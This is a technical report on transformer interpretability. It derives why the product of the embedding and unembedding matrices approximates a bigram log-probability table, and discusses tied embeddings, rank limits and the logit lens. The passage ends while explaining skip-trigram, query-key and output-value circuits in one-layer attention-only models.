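# Reading transformer residual streams through the unembedding, and what bigram statistics explain

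## The residual stream, the unembedding and bigram statistics

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and its layers add to that vector. A final matrix, the unembedding, then converts the result into one score per vocabulary entry. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, also use the unembedding to interpret vectors inside the network, because it links them to words people can read.

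Researchers multiply the unembedding matrix by the embedding matrix to get a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, then ask how far the entries reflect which token tends to follow which. This needs no text because it uses only the weights, the numbers fixed by training. Researchers also apply the unembedding matrix to vectors from the middle of the network to see which next token already scores highest. These vectors are activations, the numbers the model computes when it processes a particular text. Both analyses rely on a few facts about the architecture and a little probability.

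### One token's path through the model

This report covers GPT-style, decoder-only transformers, in which the prediction at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. Let $V$ be the vocabulary size and $d$ the width of the model. All vectors are columns. Each input token is represented by a one-hot vector $t$ of length $V$, with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has size $d \times V$, with one column per token, so $W_E t$ is the token's column.

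That column is the first state of the residual stream, the vector of $d$ numbers that the model keeps at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives $d$ as hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Some models add a second vector to it that encodes the token's position. Others introduce position only inside the attention layers, so their first state depends on the token alone.

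The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, take 12 to 96 blocks as typical, though some recent models have more.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position $i$, a head gives a weight $A_{ij}$ to every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It computes these weights from the vectors at those positions, and they sum to one. Its output is

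$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the (normalised) vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a $d \times d$ matrix belonging to that head. No other step in the model moves information from one position to another.

The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width $d$. In the original 2017 transformer, $d$ was 512 and the longer vector had 2,048 entries.

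Neither kind of layer replaces the vector in the residual stream. Each takes a normalised copy as its input and adds its output to the running total. With $a_\ell$ and $f_\ell$ for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers in block $\ell$, the state after the last of $L$ blocks is

$$x^L = W_E t + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( a_\ell + f_\ell \right).$$

The original embedding remains in the residual stream as one term of a sum, alongside the layers' outputs. A later layer can cancel it only by adding something close to its negative. The terms are not independent, because each layer computes its output from the sum so far. Removing an early layer therefore changes most of the later terms too.

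### From the final vector to probabilities

To compute scores, the model applies the final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard scale, and then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, of size $V \times d$. $W_U$ has one row per token, and a token's score, called its logit, is the inner product of that row with the normalised vector. Vectors are written as rows in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) and in Jurafsky and Martin, so their matrices are the transposes of the ones here.

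The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}} .$$

For a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a single logit means little without the others.

Everything from the residual stream to the logits would be linear if it were not for the normalisation. The older form, LayerNorm, is

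$$N(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's $d$ entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Llama 2 and many models since use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

Most of this is harmless for anyone who wants to take the sum apart. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation and so is multiplying by $\gamma$, which means that both can merge into the unembedding. Adding $\beta$ shifts each logit by a constant. What remains is the division by $\sigma(x)$, and as Elhage and colleagues point out, it multiplies every term of the sum by the same number. With $\hat{W}_U$ for the unembedding after the merger and $c$ for the constants, the logits are

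$$z = \frac{1}{\sigma(x^L)}\, \hat{W}_U \left( W_E t + \sum_{\ell} (a_\ell + f_\ell) \right) + c .$$

Each layer contributes additively to each logit, but the size of its contribution depends on the whole vector. Suppose a model of width 2 uses RMSNorm, and its residual stream contains only one layer's output, $(3, 0)$. The root mean square $\sigma$ is 2.12, so the first entry becomes 1.41 after normalization. If a second layer adds $(0, 4)$, $\sigma$ rises to 3.54 and the normalized first entry falls to 0.85, although the second layer added nothing to that entry. Analysts usually hold $\sigma$ fixed at the value it took on the text in question. This divides the logits for a single prediction exactly among the layers, but it does not give the exact logits the model would have produced without one of them.

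### Bigram probability, surprisal, cross-entropy and KL divergence

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. The bigram probability of $b$ after $a$ is the number of times that the pair occurs in a body of text, divided by the number of times that $a$ occurs:

$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(ab)}{C(a)} .$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, calculate bigram probabilities from 9,332 sentences that users put to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the bigram probability is 0.33. "Food" follows "chinese" in 82 of 158 cases, a probability of 0.52. A model that predicts from these ratios alone ignores everything before the current word, but the ratios still capture a fair amount about the language. For example, a verb usually follows "to", and a noun or an adjective usually follows "eat". Most word pairs never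 occur in the sentences, even among eight words that Jurafsky and Martin chose because they go together.

To compare such a table with a transformer, or one layer's provisional prediction with the final one, researchers need measures of how well one set of probabilities matches another. The basic quantity is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came. A quarter of the restaurant sentences begin with "i", so under the bigram table an "i" in that place has a surprisal of $-\log_2 0.25 = 2$ bits. The word "food" after "english", with a probability of 0.5, has a surprisal of 1 bit. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.)

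Cross-entropy is average surprisal. If tokens come with probabilities $p$ and the model assigns probabilities $q$, then

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k .$$

Suppose two tokens are equally likely and a model assigns them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The cross-entropy is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0.415$, or about 1.21 bits. Training a language model adjusts its weights to lower the cross-entropy, using the tokens of the training text in place of the true distribution $p$.

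Some of the 1.21 bits is unavoidable. Even a perfect model would average 1 bit on two equally likely tokens. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the excess over that minimum,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} ,$$

here about 0.21 bits. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric: with $p$ and $q$ exchanged, the same example gives 0.19 bits. A reported KL divergence is therefore hard to interpret unless its direction is known.

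### Tied and untied embeddings

$W_E$ and $W_U$ have transposed shapes, with one vector of width $d$ per token in each, so a designer can set $W_U = W_E^{\top}$, which is called tying the embeddings. Press and Wolf recommended this for the recurrent networks of the time in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) because it improved prediction and saved parameters. The saving can be large in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the two matrices make up over 73% of the parameters of Pythia 70M, a very small open model, and about 9% at 2.8 billion parameters.

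Tying no longer seems to be the more common choice for large models, although Jurafsky and Martin present it that way. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 among the small-to-medium families that still do, but DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 keep two separate matrices. Qwen3 models have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untied ones from 8 billion upwards.

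Whether the embedding and unembedding are tied strongly affects how to read the product $W_U W_E$, the table over token pairs, which in a model without layers approximates the logarithms of the bigram probabilities. In a tied model the product is $W_E^{\top} W_E$, which is symmetric, so leaving the normalisation aside, the entry for "food" after "chinese" equals the entry for "chinese" after "food". But in the restaurant sentences "chinese food" occurs 82 times and "food chinese" once. Softmax can introduce some asymmetry because it divides by a different total for each current token, but that amounts to a single adjustable number per token, so the rest of the asymmetry has to come from the layers.

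Untied embedding and unembedding matrices can differ. Lopardo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) between each token's embedding and its row in the unembedding in an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open model. The mean was 0.012. Fitting the best linear map from one matrix to the other raised it only to 0.574. The two vectors for a token are therefore quite different in this model, and $W_U$ does not undo $W_E$, despite the name "unembedding".

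Lopardo and colleagues also tested whether a matrix used for both input and output more closely resembles a separate input matrix or a separate output matrix. They used a fitted linear map to align the matrix of a tied OLMo-1B with each matrix of the untied version, and got a mean similarity of 0.719 with the output matrix and 0.525 with the input matrix. The two versions were trained on different editions of the same dataset, so tying was not the only difference between them, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia showed the same pattern. Early in training, the shared matrix receives much larger corrections from the output end than from the input end. Scaling up the input corrections reduced the bias toward the output role, which gives some direct support to the proposal that this imbalance causes it. In a tied model, then, the first vector of the residual stream comes from a matrix that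 training has shaped mainly for prediction.

### Why a readable vector need not be a used one

The unembedding accepts any vector of width $d$. Whether that vector is the state after the third of twelve blocks or a list of random numbers, softmax returns a probability for every token, and some token ranks highest. A plausible word at the top is therefore only weak evidence on its own.

The additive form of the residual stream is a better reason to expect intermediate states to give meaningful predictions when read through the unembedding. The state after block $\ell$ is a partial sum of the terms that make up the final state. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and $W_U$ to this partial sum, which gives exactly the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing. Jurafsky and Martin describe the stream as representing the current token in the early blocks and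 usually the following token in the highest ones, which would make these readings most trustworthy near the end.

The later layers do add something, though, and they may use the intermediate vector in ways that have little to do with its reading through the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and attention heads remove what earlier layers wrote by adding its negative. A vector may also hold information for use at another position. If the state at one token has a large component along the row of $W_U$ for "Paris", the model may be about to predict "Paris", or an attention head twenty tokens later may use the information that the text is about Paris. The unembedding gives "Paris" the same high score in both cases. Elhage and colleagues also found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves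 the others free for passing other information between layers.

Probes, small classifiers trained to extract a property from a network's activations, have the same problem. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a course page on such methods, lists as a pitfall concluding from a probe's high accuracy that the model uses the information. The logit lens has no trained classifier, so it cannot learn the answer from examples as a probe can, but it can still reveal information that the model does not use. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the vector and observing the output. If an intermediate state decodes to "Paris", but removing its component along the unembedding row for "Paris" does not change the final prediction, then the reading was accurate but the model did not depend on that component.

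## Derivation: why embedding and unembedding together form a bigram table

Take a transformer and remove all its blocks, so that only the embedding and the unembedding remain. Elhage and colleagues start their analysis from this zero-layer model, and they leave out biases and the final normalisation to keep the algebra simple. The logits are then

$$z = W_U W_E\, t .$$

Since $t$ is one-hot, this is a single column of $W_U W_E$. When the current token is $a$, the logit of a next token $b$ is the inner product of $b$'s row of $W_U$ with $a$'s column of $W_E$. The model is therefore equivalent to a table with one number for each pair of tokens. It has no attention layers, so it can't use earlier tokens, and its prediction after "chinese" is the same whether the sentence began "i want some" or "she is learning".

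A bigram table is easier to read with one row per current token, so let $M_{ab}$ be the logit of token $b$ after token $a$. Then $M = (W_U W_E)^\top$.

### What minimising cross-entropy does to the table

Training lowers the average surprisal of the next token. Since the zero-layer model makes the same prediction wherever $a$ is the current token, we can group the positions in the training text by their current token. If $P(a)$ is the share of positions where that token is $a$, and $q(b \mid a)$ is the model's probability for $b$, the average surprisal is

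$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a P(a) \sum_b P(b \mid a) \log q(b \mid a) .$$

For each $a$, the inner sum (with its minus sign) is the cross-entropy between the true bigram probabilities and the model's. It splits into a part that no model can avoid and a KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a P(a) \Big[ H\big(P(\cdot \mid a)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid a) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid a)\big) \Big] .$$

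Only the divergence depends on the weights, and it is zero only when $q(b \mid a) = P(b \mid a)$ for every $b$. If the weights can produce any table, the best one gives the bigram probabilities of the training text. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves the same result for contexts of any length, showing that cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the relative frequencies of the next tokens after each context.

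To turn this into a statement about logits, take the logarithm of the softmax:

$$\log q(b \mid a) = M_{ab} - \log \sum_m e^{M_{am}} .$$

The last term is the same for every $b$. So the model matches the bigram probabilities exactly when

$$M_{ab} = \log P(b \mid a) + c_a ,$$

where $c_a$ can be any number, one for each current token. This is the precise sense in which $W_U W_E$ is a bigram table. It holds logarithms of probabilities, and an analyst can compare entries within a row but not between rows, because the constants may differ.

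The derivative of the loss shows how training gets there:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial M_{ab}} = P(a)\,\big( q(b \mid a) - P(b \mid a) \big) .$$

In the restaurant sentences, "food" follows "chinese" with probability 0.52. If the model gives it 0.3, the derivative is negative, so raising that logit lowers the loss. The factor $P(a)$ makes the correction larger when the current token is common.

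If a pair never occurs in the text, its optimal logit is $\log 0$, or minus infinity, so training keeps lowering the entry without ever reaching the optimum. The entry's final value depends on how long training lasted and on the fit to the rest of the table, so a difference between two very negative entries is weak evidence about the text.

### A table for three tokens

Suppose a language has only the tokens A, B and C, with the bigram probabilities below. The logarithms are natural, and the last column subtracts each row's mean, which is one way to choose the free constant $c_a$.

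| Current token | Probability of A, B, C next | Logarithms | Logarithms minus row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | −2.303, −0.223, −2.303 | −0.693, 1.386, −0.693 |
| B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | −1.386, −1.386, −0.693 | −0.231, −0.231, 0.462 |
| C | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | −0.511, −1.609, −1.609 | 0.732, −0.366, −0.366 |

After the subtraction each row sums to zero, so the third entry follows from the first two. Two numbers per token are therefore enough. A model of width 2 can use the first two entries of each row as that token's embedding:

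$$W_E = \begin{pmatrix} -0.693 & -0.231 & 0.732 \\ 1.386 & -0.231 & -0.366 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

After A, the logits are −0.693, 1.386 and 0.693 − 1.386 = −0.693. Their exponentials are 0.5, 4 and 0.5, which add up to 5, so dividing by 5 gives the probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The same calculation reproduces the other two rows exactly.

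For any invertible $2 \times 2$ matrix $R$, replacing $W_E$ with $R W_E$ and $W_U$ with $W_U R^{-1}$ leaves their product and the predictions unchanged. The text determines the product, up to the row constants, but not the two factors. A single number inside an embedding has no meaning in terms of tokens until an unembedding vector multiplies it.

Width 1 is not enough. In a width-1 model, each token has one number $e$ as its embedding and one number $u$ as its unembedding, so the logit of $b$ after $a$ is $e_a u_b$. After A, the tokens A and C are equally likely and B is more likely than either, which requires $e_A \neq 0$ and $u_A = u_C$. But then A and C would be equally likely after every token, whereas after B the true probability of C is twice that of A. A width-1 model that keeps the first row exact can at best predict (0.375, 0.25, 0.375) after B and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) after C, giving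 KL divergences of about 0.06 and 0.15 bits in those rows.

### How large a table fits into a given width

The general limit comes from rank, the number of linearly independent rows in a matrix. A product of a $V \times d$ matrix and a $d \times V$ matrix has rank at most $d$. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) used this in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* to work out what any softmax output layer can represent. They write the true log-probabilities as a matrix with one row per context and consider every matrix obtainable by adding a constant to each row. The smallest rank among these matrices is the minimum width the model needs. If the model is narrower, it gets the probabilities wrong for at least one context, however powerful the network below the output layer. In the three-token example, the table of logarithms has rank 3. Subtracting each row's mean lowers the rank to 2, and no choice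 of constants lowers it to 1.

Real models have much less capacity relative to their vocabulary than the example. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a full bigram table has 2.5 billion entries, but a zero-layer model of width 1,000 has only 100 million weights. The model's table has rank at most 1,000, while the true table could need a rank close to 50,000. $W_U W_E$ can therefore hold only a compressed approximation to the bigram table.

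Older work on word vectors gives an idea of how such compression behaves, and Elhage and colleagues point to the parallel. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, analysed word2vec, a program that learns a vector for each word and another for each context word. It trains them to tell word-context pairs that occur in a text from random pairs, with $k$ random pairs for each real one. If the vectors are wide enough, the inner product for word $w$ and context $c$ settles at

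$$\log \frac{P(w, c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} - \log k .$$

The first term, pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two words occur together than by chance. For a related training method, noise-contrastive estimation, Levy and Goldberg get $\log P(w \mid c) - \log k$, which is the zero-layer result with the same constant in every row. But in word2vec, a context is any word within a small window on either side, so the inner products reflect which words occur near each other rather than which word comes next.

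For a bigram, $\log P(b \mid a)$ is the pointwise mutual information of the pair plus $\log P(b)$. A frequent token such as "the" therefore has a fairly high logit in many rows of a zero-layer model's table. Subtracting $\log P(b)$ first makes it easier to find a token's distinctive successors.

When the vectors have too few dimensions for an exact fit, the training objective determines how the errors are distributed. Levy and Goldberg show that word2vec's objective penalises errors more for frequent pairs than for rare ones. The zero-layer loss similarly multiplies the divergence in each row by $P(a)$, so the rows for common tokens should be the most accurate.

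It is less clear how much the width matters in practice. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With one random pair per real pair, the objective ended 31.4% away from its best possible value at width 100 and 7.4% away at width 1,000. With fifteen random pairs per real pair, the gaps were 7.8% and 6.0%, so a tenfold increase in width made little difference.

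### Which predictions the rank limit affects

Yang and colleagues suspected that the limit does serious damage, because they expected the log-probabilities of natural language to have high rank, a hypothesis they say would be difficult to prove. Their example is that "korea" often follows "north" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook of American history. They removed the limit on rank by averaging the probabilities of several softmaxes. On the Penn Treebank, a standard set of news text, this lowered perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. That is a drop in cross-entropy of about 0.07 bits per word.

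That improvement is real, but it is little evidence about bigram tables, because the "north" example compares contexts that share the same current token. A bigram table has only one row for "north", which averages over all those contexts, so it cannot separate them at any width. Language as a whole could have very high rank while its bigram part has a much lower rank.

More recent results suggest that the limit has little effect on the most likely tokens. Godey and Artzi prove that a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability, to any desired precision, whatever the vocabulary size. This works, for example, if the tokens' unembedding vectors lie at different points on a circle. A residual-stream vector that points at one of them gives that token the highest logit, and lengthening the vector raises the token's probability smoothly from $1/V$ towards 1. Basri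 and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend this to the top $m$ tokens. Their bounds allow rather large values of $m$, even when the output matrix is random.

Rows of the bigram table that spread their probability over many tokens need a wider output layer. The row for "the", which thousands of different tokens can follow, needs more width than the row for "Barack", which is usually followed by "Obama". Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) prove in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that a linear output layer can represent every uniform distribution over $k$ next tokens if its width is at least $2k$, assuming that the layers below can supply the ideal vector for each context. A width of 1,000 therefore covers uniform distributions over up to 500 tokens. If the vectors are only close to ideal, the width must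 be larger by a factor that grows with $\log(V/k)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size.

Zucchet and colleagues also estimate that, when the embeddings are random, an output layer can store a number of contexts proportional to $dV/k$. A zero-layer model has $V$ contexts, one per token, so this estimate also implies that the spread $k$ can grow only in proportion to the width $d$.

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the rank limit on real text. Izzo took about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia models, counted the tokens that followed each, and fitted a table of logits to the counts, limited only to rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. The table matched the counts far more closely than any of the trained models did, including the largest, with 12 billion parameters. This is evidence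 against the rank limit explaining most of the models' errors. Izzo cautions that the result might not hold for a larger sample, since the models had to fit about 300 billion predictions and the table had to fit only this sample. The sample also mixes single tokens with much longer strings, which are usually easier to fit at low rank because they have fewer possible successors. A table with rows only for single tokens may therefore fit less closely than this result suggests.

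Even where suitable weights exist, training may not find them. The gradient that reaches the embedding is $W_U^{\top}(q - p)$, where $q - p$ is the vector of $V$ errors in the predicted probabilities. Multiplying by $W_U^{\top}$ reduces this vector to $d$ numbers and removes any part of the error orthogonal to the columns of $W_U$. Godey and Artzi found that this part makes up 95–99% of the error's length in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3.

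To show the consequences, they also built a language in which each text repeats a single token, so the correct bigram table predicts the current token again. They prove that a width of 2 is enough for this. They trained a transformer of width 576 on vocabularies of between 1,024 and 131,072 tokens. It learned the small vocabularies easily but had more trouble as they grew, and for the largest, no learning rate they tried led to proper convergence, although each token occurred about 300 times. The rank limit cannot be the reason, since the width was sufficient in every case. The derivation above identifies the table with the lowest loss, but this experiment gives reason to doubt that training always gets close to it.

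### Tied embeddings and the order of tokens

Tying the embeddings restricts the table further. Most of the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* have tied embeddings.

A tied model's table holds inner products of embeddings, so it is symmetric: $M_{ab} = M_{ba}$. Let $Z_a = \sum_m e^{M_{am}}$ be the total by which softmax divides row $a$. Then

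$$Z_a\, q(b \mid a) = e^{M_{ab}} = e^{M_{ba}} = Z_b\, q(a \mid b) .$$

Dividing both sides by the sum of all the totals turns $Z_a$ into a probability $\pi_a$, and

$$\pi_a\, q(b \mid a) = \pi_b\, q(a \mid b) .$$

This condition is called detailed balance. Summing it over $a$ shows that $\pi_b$ is the share of positions that $b$ occupies in a long text generated by the model. The condition therefore means that the text would contain "$a\,b$" as often as "$b\,a$". A tied zero-layer model would produce "food chinese" as often as "chinese food", at any width and after any amount of training.

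There is a quick test for whether a given table meets the condition. Go round a loop of three tokens, multiply the probabilities, and compare the result with the product for the opposite direction. In a tied model the two products are equal, since they contain the same entries of $M$ and the same three totals. For the table above,

$$P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid B)\,P(A \mid C) = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24 ,$$

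$$P(C \mid A)\,P(B \mid C)\,P(A \mid B) = 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.005 .$$

They differ by a factor of 48, so no tied zero-layer model can represent this table, although an untied one needs only width 2.

An output bias, a fixed number added to each token's logit, does not loosen the condition. Each token is the next token once in either direction round the loop, so the biases contribute equally to both products. The final normalisation loosens the condition somewhat. RMSNorm divides each current token's embedding by that embedding's root mean square, which multiplies each row of the table by a separate factor. But this is only one factor for each row of tens of thousands of entries.

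Tying also favours repetition. The squared distance between two embeddings is $M_{aa} + M_{bb} - 2M_{ab}$, and a squared distance cannot be negative. After exponentiation, and with the totals cancelled, this becomes

$$q(a \mid a)\, q(b \mid b) \;\geq\; q(b \mid a)\, q(a \mid b) .$$

English often breaks this rule. "That is" and "is that" are both common, while "that that" and "is is" are rare. The three-token table also breaks it, because the probabilities of A following A and B following B multiply to 0.025, while those of B following A and A following B multiply to 0.2.

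Tied models such as GPT-2 handle word order in practice because they have layers. A feed-forward layer can change the vector for "chinese" into one that has a large inner product with the embedding of "food" without doing the reverse for "food".

### The direct path in deeper models

The product $W_U W_E$ still contributes to the logits in a model with layers, because the original embedding remains part of the final residual stream. With the normalisation held fixed and merged into $W_U$, the logits include the term $W_U W_E t$ alongside the layers' contributions. Elhage and colleagues call this term the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so it can contribute only bigram statistics.

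Other parts of the model can also contribute bigram statistics. A feed-forward layer acts on the vector at the current position and can raise the scores of tokens that usually follow the current one. An attention head can do the same by attending to its own position, and heads that attend to earlier tokens add predictions that also depend on those tokens. Training corrects the combined prediction but doesn't determine how much each part contributes.

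The derivative of the loss makes this more exact. Suppose that the entries $M_{ab}$ of the direct path could vary freely while the other paths stayed fixed. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial M_{ab}} = P(a)\,\big( \bar{q}(b \mid a) - P(b \mid a) \big) ,$$

where $\bar{q}(b \mid a)$ is the probability that the whole model gives to $b$, averaged over all positions where the current token is $a$. At the minimum the two are equal. So it is the average output of the complete model that should match the bigram probabilities. The direct path makes up the difference between those and what the other paths already predict, much as the constant term in a regression absorbs whatever the other variables get wrong on average. With a limited width it can do this only approximately.

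The three-token language shows how misleading the remainder can be on its own. After A, the correct probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 correspond to logits of 0, $\log 8$ and 0. Suppose the complete model produces exactly these logits. If the layers contribute 0, $\log 4$ and 0, the direct path has to add 0, $\log 2$ and 0, and a softmax applied to the direct path alone would give B a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.8. If the layers instead contribute $\log 16$ for B, the direct path has to add $-\log 2$, and its softmax would make B the least likely successor of A, with a probability of 0.2.

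Elhage and colleagues describe the direct path in larger models as "a kind of 'residual'". They report that it often seems to help with pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". This makes sense because layers can apply a rule like "a noun often follows an adjective" to thousands of tokens at once, but the link between "Barack" and "Obama" has to be stored for that pair. They don't measure how much of the bigram prediction passes along the direct path, and in trained models with many layers, the embeddings alone do not give the bigram predictions.

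In such a model, a large entry in $W_U W_E$ means that the direct path raises the logit of $b$ after $a$ relative to other tokens. The size of the entry does not tell us whether $b$ follows $a$ often or rarely.

The derivation also explains why $W_U$ is not the inverse of $W_E$, as Elhage and colleagues note. If it were, the current token would always have the highest logit, and the model would predict that every token repeats. That prediction would be correct for Godey and Artzi's language of repeated tokens. In the three-token language, however, A follows A only one time in ten, so A's embedding must have a low dot product with A's row in $W_U$ and a high one with B's.

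## Reading weights: skip-trigrams in one-layer attention-only models

Adding one attention layer to the zero-layer model lets earlier tokens affect the prediction, and we can still turn every weight into an entry in a table over tokens. Elhage and colleagues did this for small models they trained without feed-forward layers. The models typically had 12 attention heads of 64 dimensions each, a residual stream of width 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

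Let $t_i$ be the one-hot vector of the token at position $i$. After the attention layer, the residual stream there holds the token's embedding plus the output of every head $h$. Multiplying this sum by $W_U$ gives the logits:

$$z_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term follows one route from an input token to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which is the only term in the zero-layer model. Each head adds a term, $A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)$. The attention pattern $A^h$ mixes information across positions, and the matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ acts on the vector at each position separately.

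The equation leaves out normalisation. In a one-layer model, this does not matter at the input to the attention layer, because an analyst can normalise every column of $W_E$ in advance. Doing so does not account for the division by $\sigma$ in the final normalisation.

### Query-key and output-value circuits

Elhage and colleagues call the matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ the output-value (OV) circuit. It has one row and one column per token. Its entry in row $c$ and column $a$ is the amount the head would add to the logit of $c$ if it gave all its attention to token $a$.

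A different table determines where the attention goes. Each head has a matrix $W_Q$ that turns the vector at the current position into a query, and a matrix $W_K$ that turns the vector at every available position into a key. The attention score is the inner product of query and key. With $W_{QK}^h$ for the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the score and the resulting weight are

$$s^h_{ij} = t_i^\top \left( W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E \right) t_j , \qquad A^h_{ij} = \frac{e^{s^h_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s^h_{im}}} .$$

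The matrix in brackets is the query-key (QK) circuit, which holds a score for every pair of a current token and a source token.

The softmax over positions is the only non-linear step left. To remove it, Elhage and colleagues propose running the model twice on the same text, recording the attention patterns the first time and reusing them the second time. With $A^h_{ij}$ fixed, each logit is a weighted sum of table entries, one for each token and head plus one for the direct path. The logits are then linear in the one-hot vectors, so an analyst can divide a prediction exactly among the source tokens. The analyst can't use this division to predict the effect of changing a token, because that would also change the attention patterns.

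### One skip-trigram through both tables

A skip-trigram is a pattern "A … B C" in which an earlier token A changes the probability that C follows B. One of the paper's examples is "keep … in mind". To use invented numbers, suppose the text so far is "keep that idea in", and the QK circuit gives "in" a score of 4 with "keep" and 0 with the other three tokens, including itself. The exponentials are 54.6, 1, 1 and 1, so "keep" receives 54.6/57.6, or 0.948, of the attention. If the OV circuit has an entry of 3 for "mind" in the column for "keep", the head adds $0.948 \times 3 = 2.84$ to the logit of "mind". This multiplies the odds of "mind" by about 17 relative to any token whose logit the head leaves unchanged.

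An analyst can find skip-trigrams from the weights without running any text. If a source token has a large QK entry with "in" and a large OV entry for "mind", the weights imply a skip-trigram from that source to "in mind".

The size of the effect depends on the other tokens in the context as well as the two entries, because the attention weights must sum to one. If another 100 tokens with a score of 0 came between "keep" and "in", the weight on "keep" would drop to 0.35 and the factor of 17 would drop to about 2.8. A single extra token with a score of 6 would instead reduce the weight to 0.12. Skip-trigrams therefore compete for a head's attention, so a one-layer model is not simply a list of them with a fixed bonus for each.

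### Copying in the weights

The largest entries in these tables mostly describe copying. According to Elhage and colleagues, most heads in their one-layer models use an enormous part of their capacity for copying. The OV circuit raises the logit of the attended token and, to a lesser degree, those of similar tokens. The QK circuit directs attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. For example, an earlier "lambda" makes "lambda" more likely after the dollar sign and backslash that begin a LaTeX formula.

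Some entries make sense only if you know how the tokenizer splits text. A name such as " Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph it may split into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Other entries require outside knowledge. For example, "Israel … K" raises the logit of "nes" because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. A few heads attend mainly by position, to the current or previous token almost regardless of what it is, and a QK table over token pairs does not describe this behavior.

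Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to measure copying without reading billions of entries. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of the OV circuit $M$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if $Mv = \lambda v$. When $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the mixture of tokens that $v$ represents raises the logits of that same mixture. The mixture usually has positive and negative parts. For example, plural words might raise the logits of plural words and lower those of singular words, while singular words do the opposite.

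Before training, the OV circuits had roughly the eigenvalue distribution of random matrices, which have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues on average, and many complex ones. After training, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model had mostly positive eigenvalues, which would be very unlikely by chance. Inspection of the tables was consistent with this count.

Positive eigenvalues still do not prove that a head copies each token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and the OV circuit

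$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} .$$

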